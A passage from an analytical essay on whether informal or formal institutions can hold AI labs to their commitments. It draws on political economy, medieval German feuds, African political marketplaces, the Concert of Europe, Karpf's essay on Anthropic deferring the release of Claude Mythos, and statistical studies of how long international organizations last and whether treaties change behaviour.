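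Institutions can also help where no parliament represents lenders. In *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, Boix and Svolik (2013) ask why some dictators set up parties, legislatures and advisory councils that might constrain them. They argue that secrecy in dictatorships makes it hard for a ruler's allies to tell whether he is keeping his promises to them. Regular access to a council helps them detect a breach sooner. A ruler may accept this scrutiny because allies who can check on him have less reason to act against him on rumours.

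Andrew Hall, a professor of political economy, applies this kind of reasoning to AI labs in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). His main target is the "constitution" that Anthropic published for its model Claude, which describes how Claude should behave and tells it to resist illegitimate concentrations of power, even by Anthropic. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time. Hall sets three requirements for a genuine constitution: it divides power, the main parties have reason to comply with it, and its structures outlast their founders.

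His example for the third requirement is Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press but left no structure to bind his successors. Napoleon crushed the Prussian state within a generation. Napoleon beat many kinds of state, so Prussia's defeat is weak evidence about constitutions, but the point about succession doesn't depend on it. A lab's values could change after a stock-market listing, a takeover or the departure of its chief executive.

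Hall proposes that Anthropic begin with an outside board of five to seven members. The board would have a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations, and it could delay a model's release by 90 days, by its own vote or after a petition from employees. An independent trust or an insurer with audit rights might serve as the enforcer instead of a government, provided that Anthropic could not dismiss it or rewrite its contract alone. Hall also suggests a conditional promise that takes effect when the other leading labs accept equivalent terms, to address the worry that a lab that binds itself will lose to labs that do not.

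### Formal institutions need support too

The reply comes largely from the same writers. North and Weingast state that a constitution must be self-enforcing, and they give two reasons why the English settlement was. Parliament's side had removed two kings, Charles I and James II, so its threat to remove another was credible. It also gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, which gave him a reason to comply. Even so, the settlement might have failed if the Crown had had a standing army. North and Weingast think England's future would then very likely have been different, and perhaps closer to that of France or Spain.

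Boix and Svolik reach a similar result for dictatorships, where councils and parties work only when the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to rebel. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only if they give other elites access to the state, and with it the means to challenge him. By that standard, a safety committee that can only advise a chief executive would not constrain him. In Paine's model of authoritarian regimes, sharing power can increase the threat that other elites pose to the ruler. A ruler who expects this may prefer not to share power.

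Democracies depend on the same kind of restraint. Weingast argues that a democratic constitution lasts only if the people with the power to disrupt it choose not to. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, asks why a government that could cancel an election would hold one. Citizens might rebel against a bad government, but each sees different signs of how well it is performing and cannot be sure that others are equally angry. A cancelled or blatantly rigged election is a signal that everyone sees at once. The electoral calendar therefore helps citizens coordinate, as a public ceremony does in Chwe's account, but it is still the threat of their revolt that restrains the government. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, model elections that survive even without that threat. Ruling elites use them to share power among themselves, although no outside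 body enforces their promises.

A fine has the same weakness. Even the harshest fine does little to protect the agreement if the winner can ignore it. In the example of the two labs, let d be 0.9, so that restraint is worth 30, and let an enforcer take everything a lab earns after a breach. A breach is then worth only 5, so a lab never gains by breaking its promise. But suppose a lab that wins the lead is too powerful to fine, so the enforcer can collect only from a lab whose gamble failed. The breach is then worth 5 + 45p, since a lead that starts in the next period is worth 45 today. That exceeds 30 once p is above about 0.56. With no enforcer, the threshold at the same level of patience is about 0.44.

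Hall accepts much of this. He warns that a lab with a decisive advantage might outwit regulators and escape the pressures that restrain other companies, so its constitution has to be in place before it gains that advantage. The board he proposes would have a contractual power to delay a release, but only while a court can enforce the contract against the lab.

### What is left of the difference

If both kinds of arrangement must be self-enforcing, a formal institution still depends on a balance of power, but it can change which balance matters. A bargain that only labs enforce can fail when one lab outgrows the others. If a state enforces it, a lab would have to outgrow the state, which is much harder. This is the strongest theoretical reason to prefer formal institutions, and it applies even if the labs are perfectly sincere.

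The protection has limits, because a government strong enough to restrain every lab can also take one over. Forethought notes that the checks on a private company do not apply to a government-led project, although other countries might still restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. States would then face the commitment problem with each other, with no stronger party to enforce their agreements. Within a country, something would also have to hold the government to its own promises. North and Weingast argue that the Crown and the courts could still block Parliament after 1688, which is partly why Parliament did not simply start confiscating wealth as the Crown had.

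Formal institutions can also make a breach slower and more visible. Before 1688 the king could change the terms of a loan on his own, but afterwards he needed Parliament's consent, so lenders would have had warning and a chance to object. An informal bargain can include similar safeguards, such as a rule that labs must announce a withdrawal at a joint meeting several months ahead. But a lab in a hurry to win might skip the announcement, and no one outside the bargain would be responsible for stopping it.

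Informal bargains may have an advantage in timing, because commitments are most useful before power shifts and labs can make informal ones without waiting for a legislature. How much that early start helps depends on how quickly one lab could pull ahead and whether the parties use the time to set up a stronger enforcer.

### The last two conditions

The theory of shifting power adds two conditions to the five already given.

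- *No party about to dominate*: no party will soon be strong enough to ignore the others' retaliation, and none of the others believes that this is about to happen. Belief matters because a party that expects to fall behind may abandon the bargain while it is still strong.
- *Survival of changes in leadership*: new leaders keep a bargain that they did not make, either because it still pays them to do so or because they cannot drop it without the consent of others.

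A failure of the first of these is especially hard to offset, because patience and quick detection do little to restrain a party that no longer fears retaliation. The two conditions also interact. Suppose d is 0.9 and a new leader at either lab may end the deal, after which both labs race and get 1 each. If a breach cannot win a lasting lead, restraint is still the better choice when the chance of such an ending is as high as 44% per period. If a breach has a 25% chance of winning one, restraint is better only when that chance is below about 6%, because the lead would be permanent while the benefits of restraint end with the deal.

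## History: political orders that ran on unwritten rules

In the models, the modeller picks the probability that a new leader will drop a bargain, whereas historical cases show what leaders did with the bargains they inherited. The kings and nobles of medieval Germany had no written constitution and no court that could reliably compel a duke, and they often fought one another. In *The Rules of Conflict among the Warrior Aristocracy*, the historian Gerd Althoff argues that they nevertheless fought by rules. Nobles repeatedly agreed on these rules in council, but nobody wrote them down at the time. Althoff reconstructs them from the many cases in which writers described, praised or criticised warriors' behaviour.

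### How nobles conducted a feud

A noble who thought someone had wronged him first demanded *satisfactio*, amends that would restore his honour and cover his loss. If he did not get it, he put his case to his relatives, friends and vassals, who could refuse to fight for him. If an army then camped outside his opponent's castle, it was usually there to threaten, and it might stay for weeks or months while the parties talked. An opponent who gave in before the fighting started could expect mild terms, but the terms were harsher if he held out until his position was hopeless.

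Mediators of high rank, with access to both camps, kept the talks going and worked in confidence. In 1133, Duke Henry the Proud and the bishop of Regensburg had already drawn up their armies near the river Isar when a count named Otto inspected both. He told the bishop's side that Henry's army was stronger, which it would hardly have believed from Henry himself. He also persuaded his relative Frederick, who was fighting for the bishop, to throw himself at Henry's feet, and the battle never took place. Mediators gave advice rather than judgments, but a party that refused their advice risked isolation.

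Feuds often ended with a *deditio*, or public submission, in which one party lay face down before the other. The victor might raise him up and give him the kiss of peace, or imprison him. Mediators had settled the outcome beforehand, but the audience did not know that. The parties haggled over the details, and some paid considerable sums to keep their shoes on. The submission made the end of the feud common knowledge, and the private talks spared both sides the risk of going into it without knowing the outcome.

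### A quarrel over a hanging

In 1163 Hugo, the count palatine of Tübingen in south-western Germany, hanged a servant of Duke Welf VI for robbery but left his own men unpunished. Welf demanded satisfaction. Hugo answered humbly, and Welf turned to other things but did not consider the matter closed. His son, Welf VII, renewed the complaint several times. By now Hugo had the support of Duke Frederick, a member of the emperor's family who, according to the chronicler, envied the Welfs' fame. Hugo sent back an insult and a threat instead of making amends.

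Welf VII took his case to his relatives, friends and followers, and they agreed to help. More than 2,200 armed men, some of them sent by three bishops, camped near Tübingen one evening in September. They meant to spend the next day, a Sunday, in peace. Inside the castle, some of Hugo's supporters prayed, while others worried about reparations and a settlement. Around midday, a few of Welf's men left the camp without telling the others and scuffled with some equally rash knights from the castle. The scuffle grew into a two-hour battle, but only one man died, because the fighters wore good armour and took prisoners instead of killing. Hugo's side captured 900 men.

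Hugo had won the battle, but on Shrove Tuesday 1166, at a great council in Ulm, he lay at the feet of Welf VII while Emperor Frederick Barbarossa looked on. He left in chains and stayed in prison until Welf VII died a year and a half later. Althoff knows of no other submission that ended with a noble in chains. He suggests that the penalty was so harsh because the capture of 900 men had so damaged the Welfs' honour. He also thinks the emperor probably brokered the settlement, because Frederick could not risk a dispute with the Welfs at the time.

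The rules kept the killing low once the battle had started, and they gave both families a recognised way to stop. But they did not make Hugo answer for the original wrong while he had a powerful protector. He submitted only when the emperor needed Hugo's enemies more. Althoff notes that kings often served as mediators and could threaten to withdraw their favour from anyone who refused to make peace. So equals in this order had help policing one another from a strong figure near the top, who had no written powers over feuds and had interests of his own.

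The rules also protected very few people, only noble warriors and their retainers. These men slaughtered peasants "like cattle", in the words of the sources, and did not feel bound by the rules when they fought pagans or heretics. The Welfs' chronicler counted the burning and plundering of whole regions among the family's successes. People who had no say in the bargain therefore suffered much of the harm when it failed.

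Althoff (2020), in *Rules and Rituals in Medieval Power Games*, takes his examples from between 800 and 1200, so the unwritten rules outlived many kings and many breaches, though individual settlements were less secure. From the mid-twelfth century, parties increasingly wanted exact terms in writing, which reduced the vagueness that had often let both sides accept a peace, but no single event ended the order. Feuding continued for much longer, and the Holy Roman Empire did not ban it permanently until 1495.

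### Partisan witnesses

The details of the Tübingen feud come mainly from the *Historia Welforum*, a chronicle of the Welf family written about 1170. Its author blamed the defeat on a few careless men and called Hugo's victory undeserved. The historian Philippe Buc objects to histories built on texts like this one. In *The Dangers of Ritual* (2001), he argues that medieval writers described ceremonies to serve their own side, presenting a patron's as smooth and divinely approved and an enemy's as a sham or a disaster. They could exaggerate a ritual, invent one or leave one out. A historian who takes such a passage as fact may therefore be repeating one side's version of a quarrel.

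Althoff replies that chroniclers wanted their contemporaries to believe them, so any submission they invented had to look like the ones their readers knew. He accepts that the stories are better evidence of how people customarily behaved than of particular events.

That reply makes a convincing case that the rules existed. The Welf chronicler also recorded the capture of 900 men on his own side, which he had little reason to make up. But the reply does not show how often nobles kept to the rules. A chronicler could ignore quarrels that ended quietly and settlements that fell apart, so it is hard to see how anyone could work out from these texts what share of settlements held. The German case is good evidence that powerful people can share unwritten rules for centuries, but much weaker evidence of how much violence those rules prevented.

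### Medieval bargaining as a constitution

In *The Medieval Constitution of Liberty*, the economists Salter and Young (2023) argue that the bargaining between kings, nobles, bishops and towns in western Europe was itself a constitution, and one that favoured liberty. They treat the authority to govern as a *political property right*, which its holder could defend or trade. The holder was also a *residual claimant*, meaning he kept whatever was left after the costs of governing and so gained when his lands prospered. If every holder can resist encroachment, authority changes hands only when both sides expect to benefit. Salter and Young call this arrangement *polycentric sovereignty* and think it encouraged representative assemblies and self-governing towns, and in the long run helped make the West rich.

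In their account, the assemblies began as a tool of strong monarchs. A king summoned the leading men of his realm to coordinate with them and to make his own promises more credible. Over time, these men learned to bargain with him as a group. In this way, a forum set up to serve an informal bargain can become a formal institution without anyone planning it.

One of their examples is Magna Carta, the concessions King John of England made to his barons in 1215. It was written down, but 25 barons were to enforce it, and they could seize the king's castles if he broke his word. Since the barons were parties to the quarrel, Magna Carta was an informal bargain by the definitions used here, much like the White House Accord. It failed within three months, when the pope annulled it at John's request, and a civil war followed. After John died in 1216, his young son's regents reissued a revised version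 to win support, and in 1225 the Crown granted it again in return for a tax. It lasted because later rulers continued to have reasons to renew it.

Salter and Young do not try to prove the link between medieval liberties and later wealth. Many scholars instead credit growth to the centralized states that replaced the overlapping medieval jurisdictions. Salter and Young answer that a strong state can also prey on its subjects, and that medieval restraints made later states govern better. A more serious problem is their view that lords' interests roughly matched those of the people they governed. Because a lord lived off his land, he had a reason to protect his own peasants, but his rivals also had a reason to burn his villages. The nobles Althoff describes did this to one another regularly.

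### Where loyalty is for sale

The German nobles at least had a shared idea of what a wronged party could claim. Alex de Waal, who studies politics and conflict in Africa, describes an order with much less agreement of that kind in *The Real Politics of the Horn of Africa* (2015). In what he calls a *political marketplace*, a ruler buys the loyalty of generals, militia commanders and provincial leaders with cash, posts or permission to make money, and they keep looking for a better offer. The ruler pays them from a *political budget*, money he can spend without accounting for it. Countries run this way have ministries, parliaments and written peace agreements, but private deals largely determine what these do.

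A commander who thinks he is underpaid may mutiny or attack a town to show what his loyalty is worth. The ruler can fight him, hire away his lieutenants or offer him more. If they settle, the bargain lasts until one of them can get better terms elsewhere. In 2006 Minni Minawi, a rebel leader from Darfur in western Sudan, signed a peace agreement with the government and took a senior post in the presidency. By the end of 2010 the two sides were fighting again.

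German nobles also rebelled, submitted and returned to favour, but a noble who made an unreasonable demand could lose his friends' support. In the marketplace, a commander's price depends on how much trouble he can cause, so he can use violence to raise it. Paying off one rebel also encourages others to take up arms, and each bargain becomes harder to keep as the number of parties grows. People with neither weapons nor money have nothing to bargain with. They suffer most of the violence and have little influence over a ruler who lives on oil revenue or foreign aid instead of their taxes.

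South Sudan is de Waal's clearest example of how such bargains end. From 2006 its leader, Salva Kiir, put rival militias on the army's payroll, and most of them stayed loyal through independence in 2011. The government got nearly all its revenue from oil, but it shut down production in January 2012 in a dispute with Sudan over pipeline fees. Civil war began in December 2013. In *When Kleptocracy Becomes Insolvent* (2014), de Waal argues that Kiir could no longer pay for the loyalty he had bought. Others put more weight on Kiir's rivalry with Riek Machar, the vice-president he had dismissed in the summer of 2013, and on the ethnic killings that split the army. A shortage of money can explain why the bargain was fragile, but not, by itself, who fought whom.

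The marketplace can survive the fall of the people who run it. In April 2019, after months of mass protest, Sudan's security chiefs removed Omar al-Bashir, who had ruled for thirty years. Four years later the army and the country's most powerful paramilitary force were at war with each other. An order like this is durable in the sense used here, but it gives the public neither peace nor accountability. An informal order for AI should therefore be judged on whether it provides these as well as on whether it lasts. A government could reward each lab's restraint with contracts and exemptions for years, while the labs learned that threatening to race would get them better terms.

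### The Concert of Europe on paper and in practice

After defeating Napoleon, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia managed the affairs of Europe together in an arrangement historians call the Concert of Europe. France joined them in 1818. The founders wrote down a good deal of the arrangement, though people often describe it as informal. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists seven core agreements from 1814 to 1818. In the Treaty of Chaumont, the allies promised to stay together for at least 20 years. The Final Act of the Congress of Vienna combined many territorial settlements into one. In the Quadruple Alliance of November 1815, the four victors agreed to meet at "fixed periods" to consult on their common interests and on keeping the peace.

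The members of the Concert of Europe left enforcement mostly unwritten. The Quadruple Alliance provided for a joint response to new French aggression, but the treaties created no general duty to defend the borders they drew. British delegates wrote in 1818 that a breach was an injury which other states "may, if they shall think fit, either separately or collectively resent". The Concert had no permanent staff, and its members codified almost nothing about how it worked. They came to expect that no power would change a border without at least consulting the others, and that each could act fairly freely in its own sphere of influence.

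The regular congresses ended at Verona in 1822. After that, the powers met only to settle particular problems, yet they did not go to war with one another for another three decades. Regular congresses therefore cannot have been essential to the peace. This counts against the idea that regular ritual can substitute for a court, though occasional conferences still let the powers learn one another's positions.

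### Why the powers kept to it

In *Territory and Commitment*, the political scientist Slantchev (2005) calls the Concert of Europe a self-enforcing equilibrium, because each power kept to the settlement out of its own interest. The map drawn at Vienna satisfied the strongest powers and constrained the others. Russia, which had about 800,000 soldiers in 1816, more than the other four powers combined, took most of the Duchy of Warsaw against their wishes. Tsar Alexander I told the French envoy, "Let them drive me out if they can!" Britain kept naval and colonial questions off the agenda.

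France and Prussia had more to gain from changing borders, but a move by either would have harmed some group of states with the strength and the motive to resist. In the Concert, the states that stood to lose most from a particular change had to stop it. Slantchev therefore denies that the Concert was a system of collective security, in which every member must oppose every attack. Such systems tempt each member to leave the fighting to others.

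The arrangement faced a serious test in 1830, when the Belgians revolted against the Dutch king. Prussia could have intervened for the Dutch and France for the Belgians. France warned that it would resist a Prussian intervention, and Prussia stayed out. French leaders knew that annexing a large part of Belgium would mean war with the rest of Europe. The five powers met in London, promised to seek no territory for themselves, and agreed on an independent, neutral Belgium. When the Dutch attacked in 1831, French troops drove them out. France then asked for a small border change, dropped the request when Britain objected, and withdrew its troops.

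In 1840 France broke ranks by supporting Egypt's ruler, Mehemet Ali, against the Ottoman sultan. The other four powers signed an agreement without France and imposed their own terms on Egypt. France mobilised close to half a million soldiers, but King Louis-Philippe refused to go to war and forced out Adolphe Thiers, the minister behind the policy. The other powers readmitted France in 1841, so its exclusion was a temporary punishment, like the one in the milder rule for the two labs.

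Other scholars give more credit to what the leaders believed. Paul Schroeder argues that statesmen had learned new norms from the Napoleonic Wars. Robert Jervis argues that the wars had made them wary of fighting and that frequent meetings reduced suspicion. Slantchev replies that the meetings were often bitter and that their greater openness mainly made threats more effective. Lascurettes sides with those who stress shared principles, citing Jennifer Mitzen's point that the leaders added a promise to consult because they doubted that the new borders would keep the peace.

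Slantchev's best evidence is a pair of similar crises. Twice, Denmark tried to tie the duchy of Schleswig more closely to itself, and both times Prussia supported a revolt there. In the crisis that began in 1848, Russia, backed by Britain and France, warned Prussia against invading Denmark, and Prussia sought an armistice. In 1864 Russia made no such threat, and Prussia and Austria took the duchy. The comparison is imperfect because by 1864 Prussia had a much bolder leader, Otto von Bismarck. Even so, if shared norms had been enough to restrain Prussia, it should have held back the second time too.

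Russia's own restraint is harder to interpret. In the early 1820s Alexander I did not go to war over the Greek revolt against the Ottomans, although no coalition would have formed to stop him. Slantchev thinks Alexander held back because he was satisfied with the European settlement and did not want to endanger it. A scholar who thinks norms influence states could instead attribute his restraint to a commitment to acting with the other great powers.

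On either reading, Russia's position qualifies the condition that no party should be about to dominate. Russia was too strong for the others to coerce on the points it cared about most, but it kept the bargain for decades because it already had what it wanted. A lab or state with a commanding lead in AI could keep a bargain for the same reason, but the others would have to accept terms that suited it and would depend on its staying satisfied.

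### Who paid for the Concert and what ended it

Smaller states and peoples had little say in the Concert of Europe. The great powers restored only 38 of more than 350 German states. They took half the king of Saxony's lands, and their envoys told him they had come for his consent, not his opinion. They imposed their solutions on the Dutch and the Belgians, let Austria crush revolts in Italy, and let France restore the king of Spain. Lascurettes notes that whatever consensus existed was almost entirely limited to a small elite, and that some scholars think this helped bring the Concert down.

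Slantchev dates the end of the Vienna settlement to the Crimean War of 1853–56. The settlement did not cover the Ottoman Empire, where British and Russian interests collided. Napoleon III of France wanted to break up the system that confined his country, and he used a quarrel over the rights of Christians in Ottoman lands to turn Russia against its partners. Russia invaded Ottoman territory, lost the war that followed and had to accept the neutralization of the Black Sea. Russia, on which the settlement most depended, now wanted to overturn it. France fought Austria in 1859, and Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

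Traditional accounts blame nationalism and liberalism for the Concert's collapse, and some historians think a weaker Concert survived until 1914. Slantchev himself doubts that it could have contained Prussia for much longer, even without the Crimean War. In 1815 Prussia had reluctantly accepted lands on the Rhine in place of those it wanted in Saxony and Poland. Nobody foresaw that these lands would become the basis for its industrialization fifty years later. The bargain was vulnerable to a dispute it did not cover and to a technology that changed what each party's share was worth. An AI agreement that covered public releases but not models used inside the labs would also be vulnerable to a dispute outside its terms, and new technology could change the value of each party's share in any AI agreement.

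### An AI release compared with the Concert

In 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in software without human guidance, and several regulators welcomed the decision. In *The Mythos Deferral*, Karpf argues that this revived the Concert's way of governing. A companion essay, *The Monks and the Machine*, describes Karpf's background at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber-operations headquarters, and as executive editor of the CyberWire, a security news company.

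*The Mythos Deferral* opens with a letter of thanks to Anthropic from six authorities, including the European Central Bank and the Bank of England. Karpf acknowledges that they never sent it and that it was assembled from their separate public statements. The Concert's members, by contrast, met, argued and signed joint texts. The six statements show that some regulators approved of the same decision, but not that they had agreed on anything with one another or with Anthropic.

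Karpf reads the thanks as an admission of weakness. The regulators, Karpf argues, could not test such a model independently, had no law requiring Anthropic to consult them, and had no authority over labs in China or the Gulf. Karpf expects such informal coordination to work for a time, then less well, and finally to fail when a party refuses to cooperate.

The history supports Karpf's warning better than it supports the details. Karpf writes that the great powers coordinated "without a binding treaty", but they signed several. Karpf also thinks that reputation enforced the Concert of Europe, but much of the enforcement came from Prussian troops on the Rhine and British ships. The regulators had nothing similar to use against Anthropic, so the position that worries Karpf is weaker than the Concert's was. The Concert's own members brought it down. Prussia was a founding member, France had belonged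 since 1818, and Russia had been the settlement's main support. If AI coordination fails in the same way, the lab that ends it may be one that regulators are thanking now.

Karpf's more original argument is that informal regimes succeeded where the parties agreed on a quantity to measure. For the Montreal Protocol, it was the concentration of ozone-destroying chemicals. For the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it is the mass and enrichment of nuclear material, and for the Basel accords, it is banks' capital ratios. There is no comparable measure of whether Claude Mythos is safe enough for European banks.

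Two of these examples are formal, since the Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty and IAEA inspectors work under legal agreements. The Basel accords are a better test. They are standards agreed by a committee of central banks and bank supervisors, and no treaty obliges any country to adopt them. They deal mainly with capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Each country writes the standards into its own rules, and its supervisors enforce them on its banks. Because the bargain is informal between countries but formal within each one, its record cannot show what an informal bargain would achieve without regulators to enforce it.

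Karpf also says that physics had fixed the metric in each case, but that is not true of bank capital. The first accord, in 1988, required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted for risk. A bank with $100 million in ordinary business loans had to hold $8 million. Home mortgages counted for half as much, so $100 million of them required $4 million, and loans to the governments of rich countries could require nothing. Officials negotiated those weights. A revised accord in 2004 let large banks estimate some of the risks with their own models, which is similar to letting an AI lab evaluate its own product. In the 2008 financial crisis, some banks that had met the standard had too little capital to survive.

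People can invent a useful measure, though they can also agree on a bad one. An agreed measure helps a bargain by speeding up detection and giving the parties the same definition of a breach. Sometimes they can get both in other ways. The nobles Althoff describes had no unit of honour, and mediators worked out case by case what amends a wrong required. But everyone could see a hanging or a siege, whereas a dangerous ability in an AI model may be invisible to anyone who cannot test for it. Karpf is right that the lack of an agreed test is a serious weakness, although negotiators could probably supply a rough one, as they did for banks.

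At the Congress of Vienna, where the Concert of Europe began, a statistical committee counted the inhabitants of the territories that the powers were trading. The French envoy, Talleyrand, complained that a count of "souls" ignored the quality of the lands, but the other powers rejected his objection. The count helped them reach a bargain in 1815, but no one could tell from it how much the Rhineland would be worth to Prussia once the region industrialized. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models could become outdated in the same way if labs learned to train equally capable models with less.

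Karpf advises using the time that informal restraint provides to build formal institutions. The members of the Concert had almost forty years of peace with one another and built no such institution. Governments founded the League of Nations only in 1920, after the First World War.

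## Statistical comparisons of formal and informal arrangements

Historians study the Concert of Europe because it lasted for decades and its collapse mattered. Studying only such cases misses the many arrangements that states tried and quietly dropped, so some political scientists have listed every international body they could find and recorded what became of each.

### How long international bodies last

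*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) lists 149 informal intergovernmental organizations, defined as groups of at least three states whose senior officials meet repeatedly and share expectations but have no treaty or permanent secretariat. The Concert of Europe is the oldest on the list, and the G20 group of large economies is a current example. By 2017, only 19 of the 149, or 13%, had ended without a replacement. Another 36 had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both. The remaining 94 were still purely informal and had existed for 19 years on average.

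Formal bodies seem to do much worse. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) followed 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23 years.

But the two counts use different definitions of death. Of the 218 dead formal organizations, 61 gave way to a successor, as the League of Nations did to the United Nations, and 40 merged with another body or became part of one. If those 101 cases are not counted as deaths, the share that died falls to 21%. Vabulas and Snidal leave replaced bodies out of their 13% and treat an informal body that became formal as a survivor. If the 36 that became more formal are counted as having ended, 55 of the 149 informal bodies (37%) ended, close to the 39% for formal ones.

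Vabulas and Snidal warn that informal bodies are also younger, because states began to create them in large numbers only in the 1980s. About half of the formal organizations that died did so within 20 years of their founding, and these early deaths make up 20% of all 561 formal organizations. If replacements and mergers were as common among the early deaths as among the later ones, about 11% of formal organizations died within 20 years without being replaced or merged, which is close to the 13% for informal bodies. The true figure for informal bodies is probably higher, because short-lived informal groups may have left no record, whereas treaties stay in the archives.

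So these figures give no good reason to think that either kind lasts longer. Even that is surprising, because most theories of international organization predict that formal bodies will last longer, since they cost more to set up and their staff have jobs to defend. Vabulas and Snidal suggest that informal bodies last because states can easily change what they do. Germany, France and Poland set up the Weimar Triangle in 1991 to aid political reconciliation, and ten years later they were using it to support Poland's entry into the European Union. But a body that survives by changing its purpose may disappoint a party that joined for the original one.

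A body can also exist formally without doing anything. On 14 November 1936 Germany withdrew from the conventions that governed shipping on the Rhine, Danube, Elbe and Oder. Nobody officially dissolved the Danube, Elbe and Oder commissions, but they never met again, according to a later article by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni. Their treaties gave the other members no way to bring Germany back.

Most of the formal organizations in these counts are similar in that respect. They have a treaty and an office, but they did not need an enforcer to be counted. The comparison therefore tests whether a written agreement and staff help an arrangement last, and provides little evidence about enforcement.

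### Which bodies are most at risk

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni finds that international organizations ceased to exist in clusters around the two world wars and the Great Depression. Security organizations ended more often than average and were usually not replaced, while technical and scientific ones were the most likely to survive. An AI agreement between rival states would have features of both, since it would need technical standards but also limit something each side sees as a source of power.

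Organizations with many and varied members also lasted longer. This is consistent with the condition of few parties, because that condition counts only parties whose departure could undo the bargain, and few members of a large organization are that important. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, doubt that one state's withdrawal usually kills an organization, because the remaining members may band together. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reports that the organization died after one in six withdrawals. The danger is greater when several members leave and take much of the funding and leadership with them. A bargain among six labs can survive fewer departures, especially if two or three of the labs are far ahead of the rest.

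The counts give limited support to the hope that informal bargains will lead to formal institutions. Of the 149 informal bodies, only 11 later acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, and this took more than 20 years on average. The meetings of American states that became the Organization of American States took 122 years. Vabulas and Snidal know of no formal body that became informal. Informal bodies can also gain authority without becoming formal, and *Informal organizations over time* (2024) examines why members delegate more to bodies designed to limit delegation.

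### Why raw comparisons can mislead

Even with matching definitions and ages, the comparison would be unreliable, because states do not choose between formal and informal bodies at random. *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) argues that states choose informal bodies when domestic politics prevents them from creating a formal one, or when their negotiators are independent enough to want to keep their discretion. If states disagree about the form, the more powerful state may get the one it prefers. Formal and informal bodies also tend to cover different subjects. Security is the main concern of 32% of the informal bodies that Vabulas and Snidal list, compared with 4% of formal ones. If security bodies are more likely to die whatever their form, a raw comparison makes informality look worse for durability than it is.

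Parties that choose formal rules differ from those that do not, and those differences may themselves affect whether agreements last. An invented example shows how badly this *selection problem* can mislead. Suppose labs make 200 agreements, half of them easy to keep because cheating gains little, and half of them hard. An informal agreement has an 80% chance of lasting ten years if it is easy and 30% if it is hard. A formal enforcer raises each chance by ten percentage points, to 90% and 40%.

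| Where labs use formal enforcers | Formal agreements that last | Informal agreements that last |
|---|---|---|
| For 80 of the easy agreements and 20 of the hard ones | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| For 20 of the easy agreements and 80 of the hard ones | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

Enforcement seems to double an agreement's chance of lasting in the first row and to lower it in the second. Its real effect is the same in both, and a researcher could find it by comparing agreements that were equally hard to keep. But researchers seldom know how hard an agreement was to keep, and the parties may have misjudged it too.

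Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how often membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor appears to affect outcomes with little or no connection to trade, such as torture and literacy. They added membership as a variable to 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies. At the threshold they used, chance alone should have made membership statistically significant in nine or ten of the analyses. It was significant in about a third of them.

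They then repeated the exercise with a treaty on trade in endangered species. Joining it appeared to cut infant mortality by 8% and the probability of political instability by 43%. Such effects are implausible. More likely, countries that join treaties are already better run or more stable in ways the analyses did not capture. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes produced new false results.

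Selection does not fully account for every finding, however. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept an obligation not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons found that governments that accepted it were less likely to impose such restrictions, and Jana von Stein replied that much of the difference came from which governments chose to accept it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) then matched similar cases and still found an effect almost as large as Simmons had reported. Matching can correct only for recorded differences, so the dispute is hard to settle.

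### Treaties with and without enforcement

The largest study of whether treaties change behaviour is a review by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect overall.

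For those five subjects, the reviewers compared treaties by their procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. The reviewers planned this comparison before seeing the results and listed it in their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

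The result is consistent with the condition that the parties need a way to retaliate, and it is discouraging for an arrangement without penalties, such as the White House Accord. But it does not show that the enforcer has to be an outsider. Members of a treaty body who expel another member are themselves retaliating, as the Concert's other members did against France in 1840. The evidence supports written penalties more clearly than it supports an independent body to impose them.

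Selection could have biased the result in either direction. Governments may agree to penalties only where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. They may also insist on penalties where cheating is most tempting, which would hide some of the benefit. Chaudoin and colleagues expect treaty studies to err mostly by finding effects that do not exist, because the countries most willing to comply are also the most likely to join.

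The finding on trade treaties deserves the same caution. According to Poirier and Hoffman, two of the largest intended effects on social conditions and civil liberties came from studies of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor. The agreement seemed to reduce child labour and ease migration, but Chaudoin and colleagues found links of this kind too easily. Trade treaties more plausibly affect trade, because a country that breaks its commitments can lose access to its partners' markets.

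The review also has a measurement weakness. To combine studies of very different outcomes, the reviewers converted each result into a Z-statistic, which shows how far an estimate is from zero compared with its margin of error. A high value can mean a large effect, or a small effect in a very large sample. Where few good studies exist, a finding of no measurable effect may only reflect too little research. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that this may be true of some of the treaties.

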